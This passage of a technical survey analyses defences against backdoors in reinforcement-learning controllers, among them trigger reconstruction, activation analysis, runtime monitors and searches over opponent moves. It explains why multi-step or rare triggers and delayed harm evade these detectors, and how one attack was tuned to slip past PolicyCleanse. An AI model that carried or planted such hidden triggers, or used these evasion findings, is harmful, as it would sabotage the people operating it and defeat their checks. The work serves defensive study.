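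The detection result for You Shall Not Pass is weak in any case. Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored and five clean policies in each contest and report an F1 score of 0.667 for this one, the same score a detector would get by calling all ten policies backdoored. The 90% threshold doesn't suit these contests either. The real trigger cut the victim's win rate from 52.8% to 16.5%, a fall of only 69% even relative to its normal level.

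It is also unclear why the value network would assign too high a value to the trigger here. BACKDOORL trains its final victim to imitate recorded games, without rewards, so the victim has no poisoned value network of its own.

### SHINE: explaining runs that went wrong

SHINE avoids the search for an unknown trigger by waiting until the attacker has used it. The defender records the policy at work in an environment where the trigger sometimes appears, and then looks for an explanation of the failed runs in two stages:

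1. A separate model learns to predict each run's total reward from its steps. The steps with the most weight in this prediction are the likeliest to contain the trigger.
2. At those steps, SHINE hides as many parts of the observation as it can without changing the policy's action. Whatever it can't hide is the suspected trigger.

For an opponent's moves, SHINE averages the remaining parts at each step across the failed runs, which gives a short series of observations instead of a single one. The counting argument doesn't apply because the recordings contain the whole trigger in the right order. SHINE then retrains the policy to act well when the suspected trigger appears. Retraining requires access to the policy's parameters but not a clean environment.

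This method works only after the attack has happened. Yuan and colleagues report that 20 failed runs are enough, which may be acceptable in a video game, but the owner of a water tank would have to wait for about 20 overflows. A buyer can't use the method to check a controller before installing it.

The table shows the victims' win rates, in per cent, before and after each defence. The two papers report results for separately trained victims and different ways of presenting the triggers, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

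| Contest | BIRD, with trigger | BIRD, no trigger | SHINE, with trigger | SHINE, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5 → 46.7 | 52.8 → 48.2 | 17.9 → 48.2 | 49.8 → 49.5 |
| Sumo | 11.2 → 25.1 | 28.9 → 27.2 | 10.4 → 32.4 | 29.3 → 33.5 |
| Run to Goal, ants | 22.5 → 43.1 | 49.7 → 44.2 | 16.2 → 52.4 | 52.0 → 52.9 |

Both methods restored most of the lost wins, and SHINE did so without harming ordinary play. Some of SHINE's gain came from practice against the trigger. When Yuan and colleagues retrained the victims in the same environment without identifying the trigger, the win rates rose to 27.8%, 23.6% and 37.6%. Identifying the trigger added another 9 to 20 percentage points. The BIRD experiments used further training in clean conditions as a comparison, and it barely helped.

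SHINE's second stage may work less well on a backdoor with a persistent effect. If the tank controller has switched to permanent full pumping, SHINE could hide the whole reading and the pump would still run. The explanation would then be empty, unless the first stage had picked out the steps at which the trigger itself appeared. A brief trigger that comes long before the damage would be harder to pick out than an easy one such as standing still for 25 steps at the start of a game.

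In the Plan2Cleanse paper, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind BIRD) write that they could not reach SHINE's published performance, despite using the official code for Atari games and exchanging several emails with SHINE's first author. Their attempt involved patches in Atari images, so it doesn't directly contradict the results on opponents. But as far as the Plan2Cleanse comparison shows, nobody has reported independently reproducing those results either.

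### Tests on triggers that change from step to step

BIRD and SHINE both report attempts to test their defences against a harder attack, in which the patch moves around the image, but neither managed to train an effective one. In Space Invaders, the moving patch lowered the agent's score from 580 to only 510 in the untargeted version and 445 in the targeted one. In Pong, the score fell by 1.2% in the untargeted version and 30.3% in the targeted one. These attacks are too weak to show whether the defences would work against a strong one.

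The four-corner patch in the *BehaviorGuard* experiments did work as an attack, but a one-step method could find it in any one of the four pictures. The success of BIRD and SHINE there therefore doesn't settle whether a sequence trigger can be reconstructed one observation at a time either.

Attack papers provide less evidence about reconstruction than their claims suggest. The cloud-scheduling paper reports no defence tests, and the retraining tests for BACKDOORL and *Fox in the Henhouse* don't show whether a defender could have found the trigger.

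Yu and Liu tested existing defences on their driving backdoor and report that none detected it. They explain that methods such as Neural Cleanse examine isolated inputs, while their trigger extends over several. This agrees with the counting argument, and their recurrent policy is a fair test case, since a memoryless policy could hardly learn the same highway triggers. However, Yu and Liu chose the defences themselves, and a method that examines isolated inputs was bound to fail on a trigger of four or five steps. The result supports the case against one-step reconstruction but doesn't show how well a search over whole manoeuvres would have worked.

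## What can activation analysis see, and what does it miss?

A defender can also look for a backdoor inside the network. Activation analysis records the network's activations, which are the values its units take on different inputs, and searches them for unusual patterns. The two standard methods, both from 2018, were designed for image classifiers. They can find a backdoor only in data that contain its trigger, and a buyer who has recorded only normal operation doesn't have such data.

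### Two ways to sort activations

Activation clustering checks a set of training data for poisoned samples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Sort the samples by label.
3. Compress the activations to a few dimensions, because clustering works poorly in very high dimensions.
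4. Split the samples under each label into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

Activation clustering assumes that a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker get the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. But k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the most important step is the last one, deciding whether either cluster is poisoned. One test compares their sizes. Clean data should split roughly in half, while data with 10% poison should produce one cluster of about 10%. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), the published code treats any cluster with less than 35% of the samples as suspicious. Another test measures how clearly the clusters are separated. A third trains a new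 network without the suspect cluster and checks whether it gives those samples their existing labels.

The other method, spectral signatures, comes from Tran, Li and Madry. It gives each sample an outlier score. Write $r_i$ for the activations of sample $i$, $\bar{r}$ for the average over all samples with the same label, and $v$ for the direction of length 1 in which these activations vary most. The score is

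$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the network on the rest.

Suppose clean activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the samples are poisoned, which shifts their activations by 10 units in one direction. The variance in that direction is then $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 10^2 = 5.75$, so $v$, the direction of greatest variance, points that way. A sample's score is its squared distance from the mean along $v$, which averages about 91 for poisoned samples and 1.3 for clean ones. If the shift were only 2 units, the variance would be 1.19. If ordinary variation in another direction were larger than that, $v$ would point there instead, and the scores would do little to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

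### Why control data fit these methods badly

Both methods assume that the defender has the poisoned samples. A buyer without the training data can run the policy and record new data, but the new data will include the trigger only if it happens to occur during those runs.

The methods also assume separate, labeled inputs. If a policy has only a few actions, the defender can use the chosen action as the label, but this doesn't work for a pump that can run at any speed. The tank's owner could divide the speeds into bands, but a backdoor trained only to produce a low reward could spread its harmful steps over several bands.

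Successive activations of a controller are also strongly correlated. The water level and the town's demand change slowly, so k-means might separate only day from night. The correlation means that a long recording contains less information than its length suggests. If each activation has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, a day's 8,640 readings estimate the average activation only as precisely as 43 independent readings would.

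Finally, both methods assume that a poisoned sample leaves a trace in its own activations, but the early steps of a sequence trigger can't reliably do so. A recurrent network's activations depend only on its inputs so far. The toy tank trigger (middle, high, high, middle) begins with an ordinary middle reading, so the activations at that step are identical to those in a normal run with the same readings. The next two readings may change a stored count, but they would also change it in an ordinary run that begins the same way. Only the fourth reading distinguishes the trigger from ordinary runs. If a defender labels all four steps as poisoned, the method has to separate samples that may be identical to clean ones.

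### Two tests on a driving policy

Yu and Liu applied both methods to their recurrent driving policy, whose trigger is another car's manoeuvre over several steps. They recorded 24,000 samples on the simulated highway and sorted them by the policy's five actions. Of these samples, 494 (2.1%) were poisoned. Neither method identified the poisoned samples. Their spectral scores lay within the range of the clean ones, and the clusters did not match the true division between poisoned and clean samples.

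For some actions, they describe the clustering result as completely opposite to the truth. Taken literally, this would mean that k-means separated the two kinds of sample but swapped their labels. But they also write that the activations were indistinguishable, so the wording is probably imprecise.

The detector missed the backdoor even though the data included the poisoned steps, so a missing trigger can't explain the failure. The policy crashed after every highway trigger and rarely otherwise, so the activations that determine its actions must have differed at some steps. The detector probably missed this difference because it was small compared with the ordinary variation in traffic. Yu and Liu also took the activations from the layer just before the output, whereas the policy's memory is in an earlier recurrent layer.

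The test doesn't show that the sequence trigger caused the failure, because it includes no comparison with an instant trigger. Activation clustering sometimes fails on classifiers too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that k-means can separate poisoned images perfectly when the trigger is easy to see, but not when it is subtle. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), activation clustering failed against all three attacks on networks that process program code. In one test, only 0.3% of the samples in the smaller cluster were poisoned.

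Yu and Liu discuss Neural Cleanse but tested only these two methods, so their results are evidence about activation analysis and don't directly test trigger reconstruction.

### When the trigger is missing from the data

The grid experiments of Yang and colleagues show that activation analysis can miss a backdoor solely because the defender has no data from runs with the trigger patch. The units that stored the trigger visibly left their normal range once the patch had appeared, but usually stayed within it in runs without the patch. A defender who had recorded only runs without the patch could have applied any clustering method and found nothing, even though the network stored the trigger clearly.

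Their trigger was instant, but the argument applies even more strongly to sequence triggers, because they can be made extremely rare. By the earlier estimate, one of the cloud-scheduling triggers would occur by chance about once in 70 million jobs. A recording of a million jobs instead of a thousand would give a more precise normal range but would probably still not include the trigger.

Accidental activations give the defender a better chance. In the empty 23×23 grid, the same units left their normal range without any patch. Recording the policy in many unusual conditions may therefore be more useful than recording more hours of normal operation.

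### Learning the normal range

A defender without poisoned samples can measure the normal range of each activation and raise an alarm when an activation leaves that range during operation. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested this on a version of Ashcraft and Karra's LavaWorld task, with a cross of lava as the trigger. This trigger appears in a single time step, and the agent used a convolutional network with no recurrent layer.

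They first compared the activations of 256 units when the cross was in view with those when the goal was in view, using 1,000 episodes of each kind. Many units differed significantly. They then built a simple detector from 10,000 episodes without the trigger:

1. For each unit, find the range that contains the middle 96% of its values.
2. While the agent is running, count the units outside their range.
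3. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

Each unit is outside its range 4% of the time, so with 256 units, about ten would be outside at an average step. The paper says in one place that the detector used only 64 units. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without one. The paper gives the highest AUC as 0.96 in its introduction and 0.98 in its results. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

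A false alarm rate of 3% is high for a rare trigger. If one episode in 10,000 contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each real one. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human after an alarm, but a human who received that many false alarms would probably stop taking them seriously.

The detector may also respond to unusual scenery rather than to a backdoor. A cross of lava is rare, so it might produce unusual activations in a clean agent too. Vyas and colleagues trained a clean agent but don't report how often the detector raised an alarm when that agent saw the cross. Such an alarm would still be useful to an owner who wants to stop the attack, but it wouldn't show that the policy has a backdoor.

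### Filtering the observations

An input filter is meant to remove the trigger before it reaches the policy. Vyas and colleagues tested one that Bharti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. It finds the directions in which clean observations normally vary, then removes the part of each new observation that lies outside them. A white square in the corner of an Atari picture disappears because the clean pictures never vary there.

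In Breakout, the filter removed a square trigger and restored the agent's performance. Vyas and colleagues then tried a missing tile in the wall of bricks as the trigger. Tiles normally disappear during play, so the filter left the gap in the picture and the agent's performance did not recover. Changing the number of clean samples and the number of directions the filter kept did not help. The filter also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

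A sequence of ordinary readings would defeat this kind of filter. Each reading lies within the normal variation, so the filter passes it on unchanged. In the tank, the observation is a single number that varies constantly, so the filter has no direction to remove.

Filtering several readings together could work better. The water moves slowly, so a window of four tank readings normally contains no rapid zigzag, and a filter could flatten one if it appeared. Filtering would not help with the scheduling attack if job lengths are independent, because a window of independent lengths varies in every direction.

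### Watching and resetting the hidden state

The hidden state is the natural place to look for unusual values in a recurrent policy. Yang and colleagues proposed a possible defence that monitors it during operation and either warns the user or resets the state when it moves into an abnormal range, but they did not test this.

An activation monitor can detect a sequence trigger only when the trigger is complete or nearly complete, since the earlier steps also occur in ordinary runs. Detection may still come early enough to prevent harm if the attacker has made the policy wait for an important decision before misbehaving, but not if the backdoor acts at once.

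The monitor also has to tolerate values that briefly leave their normal range. The hidden state of their agent contains 192 numbers. If each left its normal range on one step in 1,000, independently of the others, at least one would be outside on 17% of steps. The owner could set the monitor to raise an alarm only when a value stays outside for ten steps. In the tank, this takes 100 seconds, which might be soon enough to stop the pump. In Yu and Liu's highway attack, the car crashes on average within 2.6 seconds of the trigger, and an alarm after ten steps would come far too late.

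Clean policies may also need lasting memory, for example to complete a long U-turn out of a dead end, a case Yang and colleagues mention. If the monitor reset the agent's memory halfway through the turn, the agent might lose its record of the dead end and go back in.

A full reset discards everything else the policy has stored. The tank controller might lose its estimate of the evening demand and need many minutes of readings to rebuild it. It would also be in the middle of a run with the memory of a policy that has just started, which may never have happened in training. An attacker who knew about the monitor could trigger resets just to make the policy perform badly.

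A partial reset looks more promising. When Yang and colleagues changed only the units with a lasting response, their agent changed its destination but still avoided the holes. Resetting these units alone might cancel the trigger without damaging the agent's other skills. But Yang and colleagues found the units by comparing runs with and without the patch, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make this comparison.

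### Finding a backdoor without its trigger

A buyer can't use a monitor to decide whether to accept a policy. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) try to inform that decision using only ordinary observations. Their method examines how strongly a policy's outputs respond to small changes in its input, rather than examining its activations. They expect backdoor training to distort these responses even when the trigger is absent. For example, an agent that has learned to walk into lava after a trigger may treat nearby lava as less dangerous than a clean agent does.

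Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the method in more detail. For each ordinary observation $o$, it computes the Jacobian

$$J(o) = \frac{\partial\, \text{(action scores, predicted value)}}{\partial\, o},$$

a table of how much each output changes when each part of the observation changes slightly. A second neural network receives these tables for many observations, together with a measure of how random the agent's actions are, and classifies the agent as clean or backdoored. It learns to do so from agents whose status is known.

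The report covers TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran public contests in backdoor detection. The method reached an AUC of 0.99 on the programme's LavaWorld agents and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on a version with randomly placed lava. One advantage over the activation monitor is that the method needs no trigger in its data.

However, the agents were probably not recurrent. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's environments and similar agents, and its networks for these two tasks are all convolutional or fully connected. The triggers are also instantaneous. One changes all the numbers in the observation, and another is a cross of lava squares.

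A sequence trigger could be much harder to detect in this way. In the earlier tank controller model, matching readings raise a stored value $c$ until the backdoor switches on. As $c$ rises slightly from zero, the chance of full pumping changes at a rate of about 0.026 per unit with the gradual switch, but only 0.000000015 with the sharp switch, which no test could distinguish from zero. The method would then have to rely on other changes that the attacker's training happened to leave in the policy's ordinary responses.

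This method also requires many example agents. Vyas and colleagues call this impractical for most users, citing the 300 models for training and testing in the TrojAI contest. The good result on random lava suggests that a buyer may be able to reuse a detector trained on a similar task, but both tasks involve crossing a grid without touching lava. A detector trained on them might not work for a water tank.

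### Backdoored agents that need memory

A later TrojAI round used recurrent agents. In Colorful Memory, an agent sees a key or a ball in its starting room, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the far end. It can't see both ends at once, so it has to remember the first object. The walls have random colours, and a certain colour pattern makes a backdoored agent choose the wrong object. Ashcraft and colleagues used policies with two recurrent layers and three kinds of trigger.

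| Trigger | Coloured squares | Possible patterns | What the agent must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room pattern | 3 | 216 | The pattern, all the way down the corridor |
| End pattern | 9 | 10,077,696 | The pattern, while turning towards an object |
| Both patterns | 12 | 2,176,782,336 | The room pattern until the end pattern appears, then that both have appeared |

The combined trigger is a sequence trigger because neither place shows both patterns. Some agents initially chose the wrong object when the colours only resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these errors by also training the agents on near misses. In testing, all 24 backdoored agents that they selected for their results then responded to every trigger and made no mistakes when no trigger was present.

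Reese and colleagues analysed 17 detectors from five teams in a contest round with 48 agents. The detectors had an average AUC of 0.947, which overstates how well a typical entry did because the analysis included only detectors that met a minimum score. The result shows that detectors can distinguish backdoored agents from clean ones even when the agents have memory. It doesn't show that activations reveal such backdoors, because the programme's teams relied mainly on analysing parameters and reconstructing triggers.

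The detectors correctly classified 92% of agents whose settings included an end pattern, but only 77% of the others. There were 16 others, probably eight with only a room pattern and eight clean ones trained for comparison. The room pattern should be the easiest trigger to record, since it appears by chance in one episode out of 216. It may have been harder to detect because learning three colours changes a network less than learning nine.

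The published breakdown has no separate result for agents that needed both patterns. With random colours, their trigger would appear about once in 2.2 billion episodes, so a defender who relied on recordings of ordinary runs would almost certainly never see it.

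## Can a search over action sequences find the trigger?

A defender with no recording of the trigger can try to activate the backdoor in a simulator. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse do this by searching for a sequence of opponent moves that makes the suspect policy fail. In published tests, they exposed most of the backdoored agents. But these agents were all built with the BACKDOORL method, and many failed after moves that only loosely resembled the attacker's trigger.

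### Training an opponent to provoke the backdoor

Guo et al. introduced PolicyCleanse in 2022 as TrojanSeeker and presented a revised version at a conference in 2023. The method trains an opponent solely to make the suspect agent do badly. The suspect agent doesn't learn during the search, and the tester needs its actions and rewards but not its parameters.

Each practice game has two phases. In the performing phase, the opponent makes $N$ moves, 40 in the ants' race and 10 in the humanoid contests. In the observing phase, it stays still for another 50 steps while the tester adds up the suspect's rewards. The opponent learns to maximise

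$$-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R_t + \gamma^N B,$$

where $R_t$ is the suspect's reward at step $t$. $B$ is a large bonus if the suspect fails during the observing phase and an equally large penalty if it doesn't. In the early version, $B$ is 1,000 or −1,000.

The observing phase works because a triggered BACKDOORL agent keeps failing even if its opponent stands still. But the failure takes time to show. In a test on humanoids, detection accuracy rose with the length of the observing phase and peaked at 50 steps.

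A humanoid fails if it falls over. For ants, the tester first plays 500 games against a motionless opponent to measure how much reward the suspect normally loses. A larger loss counts as a failure if its anomaly index, calculated as in Neural Cleanse, is at least 4.

The backdoor can't activate from some starting positions, so Guo and colleagues train a separate opponent for each of many random seeds, the numbers that fix the random parts of a game. They classify an agent as backdoored if any of these opponents finds a trigger.

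### Why the reported detection rates differ

Published results for PolicyCleanse range from 12% to 100%, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | At least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids | Share of seeds on which the search found a trigger within 2,000 training rounds |
| Guo and colleagues | 100% | Share of agents classified correctly after searches on many seeds |
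| Chen and colleagues | 59.5% for ants and 60.9% for humanoids | Share of seeds on which the search found a trigger within 1,000 episodes |
| *PolicyGuard* | AUC of 0.718 | Ability to tell steps with an active backdoor from normal steps |
| *PolicyGuard*, hard-coded backdoors | AUC of 0.503 | The same ability when the backdoor is ordinary program code |

A low success rate per seed is compatible with perfect classification, because one successful seed is enough to expose a backdoor. If searches succeed independently on 11.6% of seeds, 38 seeds give a 99% chance of at least one success. Guo and colleagues usually needed far fewer. In three of the four contests, one seed exposed about 80% of the backdoored agents, and three seeds exposed all of them. The figures of 11.6% and 36.6% probably come from weaker versions of the attack, in which the triggered agent stands still or moves at random.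 Those agents failed less often, and their triggers were harder to find.

Chen and colleagues reran PolicyCleanse to compare it with their own method, Plan2Cleanse. Their PolicyCleanse figure for humanoids was lower than the original result of about 80%, which took 3,000 episodes. They attribute the difference to their shorter search.

*PolicyGuard*, which has the same first author as PolicyCleanse, uses that method to identify individual steps at which the backdoor is active, rather than to classify a whole agent. The test data contain only the first four steps after each activation, but PolicyCleanse normally observes an agent for 50 steps, so this low score is weak evidence about how well it classifies whole agents. The result for hard-coded backdoors suggests a more serious weakness, which is that the search depends on triggers being easy to approximate.

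### Searching a tree of moves

Plan2Cleanse, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, doesn't train an opponent. It builds a tree in which each node is a situation in the game and each branch is a possible move by the opponent. The search repeats the following steps until it has used up its budget:

1. Start from the current situation and follow the tree down to a node that needs a new move.
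2. With a set probability, draw the new move at random from all possible moves. Otherwise, draw it from the region around the most harmful move tried so far.
3. Simulate this move and the suspect's reply, then continue the simulation to a set depth.
4. Score the sequence by how much reward the suspect lost.
5. Update the scores of the earlier moves that led to this point.

The search then replays the sequences with the highest scores to check that they reliably make the suspect fail.

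The region in step 2, called a Voronoi cell, contains every move that is closer to the most harmful move tried at that node than to any other move tried there. Suppose a move is a single number between 0 and 1, and the search has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If 0.5 did the most harm, its cell runs from 0.35 to 0.7, and the next move comes from that interval. Each new move divides the cell, so the search gradually concentrates on a smaller range.

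The update in step 5 is

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t^{(-)}$ is the negative of the suspect's reward and $a_t$ is the opponent's move. Many tree searches average the results of all continuations, but this one keeps only the most harmful. Suppose an opening move has 50 continuations, and just one of them completes the trigger and costs the suspect 100 points. Ignoring the discount factor, the average would give the opening move a score of 2, which is easy to overlook. The maximum gives it a score of 100.

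Taking the maximum also tends to select chance results. If the suspect's reward varies at random, the worst of 1,000 games will typically be more than three standard deviations below the mean. The replays should remove most of these false candidates. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the detection rate hardly changed, and the search produced no false alarms in 100,000 episodes.

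### What the searches found

Chen and colleagues tested both methods in simulations of ants, humanoids and a mobile phone network. In the network, a controller assigns phones to base stations and sets the transmission power. The attacker controls one phone and triggers the backdoor by sending a series of crafted signals. A sequence counts as a trigger if another phone with a stable signal then loses its connection.

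The backdoors in the network fall into three groups by responsiveness, which is how often the real trigger works. The table shows the percentage of seeds on which each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes, with standard deviations.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Network, high responsiveness | Network, moderate | Network, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 58.6 ± 23.5 | 3.0 ± 2.1 | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 1.5 ± 0.8 |
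| Backdoored policy, no trigger | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5 ± 17.5 | 60.9 ± 8.3 | 94.9 ± 1.6 | 48.4 ± 20.8 | 12.1 ± 13.3 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6 ± 3.2 | 99.7 ± 1.0 | 93.6 ± 2.7 | 90.6 ± 6.5 | 73.5 ± 17.8 |

Plan2Cleanse did much better than PolicyCleanse in four of the five settings. In the network, PolicyCleanse was slightly ahead on the most responsive backdoors, although the paper describes Plan2Cleanse as consistently better there. On humanoids, Plan2Cleanse did far better than random moves, which shows that reward feedback guided the search. On ants, PolicyCleanse was hardly better than random moves.

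The hardest network setting may matter less in practice than its figures suggest, because a backdoor with minimal responsiveness rarely activates even when the attacker uses the correct trigger, which makes it of little use to them. None of the three groups tests a more worrying kind of backdoor, which would respond every time to one exact sequence and never to anything similar.

### How much of the trigger does the search need to find?

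The searches didn't have to reconstruct the attacker's whole sequence. The real triggers were normally 25 steps long, but in the humanoid contests PolicyCleanse's opponent made only ten moves before it stood still. Guo and colleagues also varied the real trigger's length from 10 to 50 steps and found that longer triggers were easier to detect. They would have been harder to find if the agents had required the complete sequence.

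The success of random moves on ants supports the same conclusion. Random search found a trigger in 58.6% of searches of 1,000 episodes, or about one success per 1,100 episodes. Each ant move consists of eight numbers. If the backdoor required every number to fall within a particular tenth of its range, only one random move in 100 million would match even a single step of the trigger. The ants must therefore have responded to a far wider range of moves.

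Chen and colleagues argue that their search recovered the real triggers. To support this, they measured the distance between the sequences it found and the real trigger, where identical sequences would have a distance of 0. For humanoids, the average distance was 2.5 for the found sequences and 3.7 for ordinary sequences from a clean model. For ants, the averages were 1.9 and 2.4. Chen and colleagues describe this as a close match, which seems too strong, because the found sequences have something in common with the trigger but are far from copies of it.

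A backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger could defeat both methods. PolicyCleanse did no better than chance on the hard-coded backdoors in *PolicyGuard*, which use an "if" statement to switch to a losing policy when the trigger appears. The search may have failed because these programs respond only to the exact trigger, so it gets no feedback when it comes close. This is likelier than the paper's explanation that optimisation can't work on a backdoor that was never learned. PolicyCleanse examines only the suspect's behaviour, so it shouldn't matter whether the switch was learned or programmed. Plan2Cleanse relies on the same feedback, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it on hard-coded backdoors.

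Neither method has been tested on the scheduling triggers, the driving manoeuvres or the StarCraft movements either. There is better reason to think the policy has to follow a sequence in those attacks. The tester could search over job lengths in the scheduler or over another car's actions in traffic, but no published result shows how well this would work.

### Would a clean agent fail too?

A search for moves that make an agent fail might also succeed against a clean agent. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat clean agents by behaving strangely, and PolicyCleanse trains its opponents in much the same way. Its observing phase offers some protection against these false positives, because the opponent has to stop moving before the tester measures most of the damage, so confusing the agent for a moment isn't enough.

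Guo and colleagues searched 50 clean agents for each contest and found no trigger in any of them. This is encouraging, although with 50 agents the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. A bigger problem is that all the backdoored agents were LSTMs, while the clean agents were LSTMs only in Sumo and memoryless networks in the other three contests, according to the paper's appendix. Strange moves could affect a clean LSTM for longer than a memoryless network, because they can leave a trace in the LSTM's memory.

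Chen and colleagues also ran their full search on clean policies in every environment and found no valid triggers, but they don't report how many clean policies they tested. The row of zeros in their table comes from a different check, which showed that backdoored policies don't fail when run without any trigger. That check doesn't show whether the search would find a valid trigger in a clean policy.

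The test for ants is likely to produce some false candidates. Its threshold is four standard deviations above the typical loss, estimated from 500 random sequences. If losses were normally distributed, about one random sequence in 32,000 would exceed it, and around 3% of 1,000-episode searches would produce a false candidate before the replays. That 3% is far below the 58.6% success rate of random moves, so chance alone can't explain the success rate unless extreme losses are much more common than a normal distribution predicts.

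Another useful test would be to replay each discovered sequence against a clean agent of the same design. If the clean agent also failed, the sequence would reveal a general weakness rather than a backdoor. The buyer might want to reject the policy in either case, since a robot that falls over after ten unusual moves isn't safe.

### How longer triggers and delayed harm enlarge the search

Suppose an opponent has five possible moves at each step, and the backdoor responds to only one exact sequence. A tester who knows the trigger's length tries sequences at random. The last column shows how many attempts the tester would need on average if each correct move visibly reduced the reward, so that the tester could find the moves one at a time.

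| Trigger length | Possible sequences | Chance of success in 1,000 random attempts | Average attempts if each correct move is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 80% | 12 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 27% | 15 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 6% | 18 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.3% | 24 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 0.01% | 30 |

Each additional step in the trigger multiplies the number of attempts by five when the search gets no feedback, but adds only three attempts when feedback is perfect. Tree search therefore helps with long triggers only if the suspect policy reacts to parts of them.

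Each step of delay before the harm adds less to the search than an extra step in the trigger, provided that the tester waits long enough to see the harm. In the same example, a four-step trigger with immediate harm takes an average of 625 random attempts, or 2,500 simulated steps. If the harm appears 50 steps later, each attempt takes 54 steps and the total rises to 33,750. A delay of 1,000 steps raises it to about 630,000. An eight-step trigger with no delay would need over three million steps.

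A tester who stops observing too early won't find the backdoor. Guo et al. designed their slow-losing victims to evade PolicyCleanse, with backdoors that did much less harm than BACKDOORL's. They adjusted the losing policy 10 to 13 times, making it less damaging until the search could no longer find a trigger within 5,000 training rounds. A tester could respond by extending the observing phase from 50 steps to 500, but this would make each ten-move humanoid game 8.5 times as long.

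It is less clear how much delay Plan2Cleanse can tolerate. Its search depth is 10 steps for humanoids and the phone network and 60 for ants, and the published algorithm ends each simulation at that depth. In one experiment, however, Chen and colleagues removed all rewards except a final 1 for winning or −1 for losing, and the search still found triggers almost every time. A ten-step simulation would normally end before the agent received any reward, so these simulations presumably continued until the end of the game, but the paper doesn't explain this.

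### How long does a search take?

PolicyCleanse usually finds its first trigger within 1,000 training rounds. On a single graphics card from 2018, 1,000 rounds took 138 minutes for ants and 154 minutes for humanoids, and the full 2,500 rounds took about six hours. That is short enough for a buyer who tests a controller once before installing it, even if they have to repeat the search on several seeds.

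Chen and colleagues report that Plan2Cleanse needs far less simulation than PolicyCleanse, averaging 46 environment steps per trigger instead of 765 for humanoids, and 384 instead of 1,296 for ants. These figures are hard to interpret. At a search depth of ten, 46 steps amount to fewer than five complete sequences, which seems too few for any feedback to guide the search. The unit may be episodes, but then the 1,296 for PolicyCleanse would exceed the main experiment's limit of 1,000 episodes. The paper gives no running time for the search that would resolve this.

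Both methods also need a simulator in which the tester controls the opponent. For a water tank, the tester would have to simulate the town's demand and search over demand patterns. If the simulated water moved differently from real water, the search might miss a trigger or find one that could never occur. The tester must also decide in advance what counts as harm. A search only for overflows would miss a backdoor that wasted a little electricity every night.

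### Repairing the policy

PolicyCleanse uses the triggers it finds to retrain the suspect agent. It records games in which the agent failed, looks for better actions at each step, and trains the agent to imitate both the corrected games and ordinary ones. The fine-tuning test in BACKDOORL used only ordinary games.

This retraining raised win rates by at least 3% more than ordinary fine-tuning in all four contests. In the ants' race, performance fell once the training data included more than 1,000 of the discovered triggers, while about 1,500 gave the best results in the other contests. The repair took about two hours per agent.

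Plan2Cleanse leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and intervenes while the policy is running. It compares each opponent move with the triggers found earlier. If the move falls in a dangerous region, the method generates several alternatives by making small random changes to the policy's next action, simulates them, and chooses the one with the best result over the next few steps. Otherwise, the policy acts as usual.

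In the humanoid race, PolicyCleanse raised the backdoored agents' win rate against triggers from 34.7% to 39.7%, and Plan2Cleanse raised it to 53.3%. Plan2Cleanse's result is higher than the clean agent's 47.0%, so some of its gain probably came from the extra planning and not from removing the backdoor. Testing the clean agent with the same planner would have shown how much.

PolicyCleanse worked better than Plan2Cleanse for ants, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ants' trigger behaviour is subtler and more spread out over time, and so harder to correct within a few steps. In the phone network, Plan2Cleanse kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second even with moderately and minimally responsive backdoors, close to the clean controller's rate of 12.1.

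Replanning also improved results on Atari games with instant triggers. It raised the average result in Pong from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 means winning every time. In Breakout, the score rose from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 when no trigger appeared. To locate the patch, the method covers one part of the picture at a time and checks whether the policy changes its action. This requires pictures that already contain the trigger, so it can't find a trigger that hasn't appeared.

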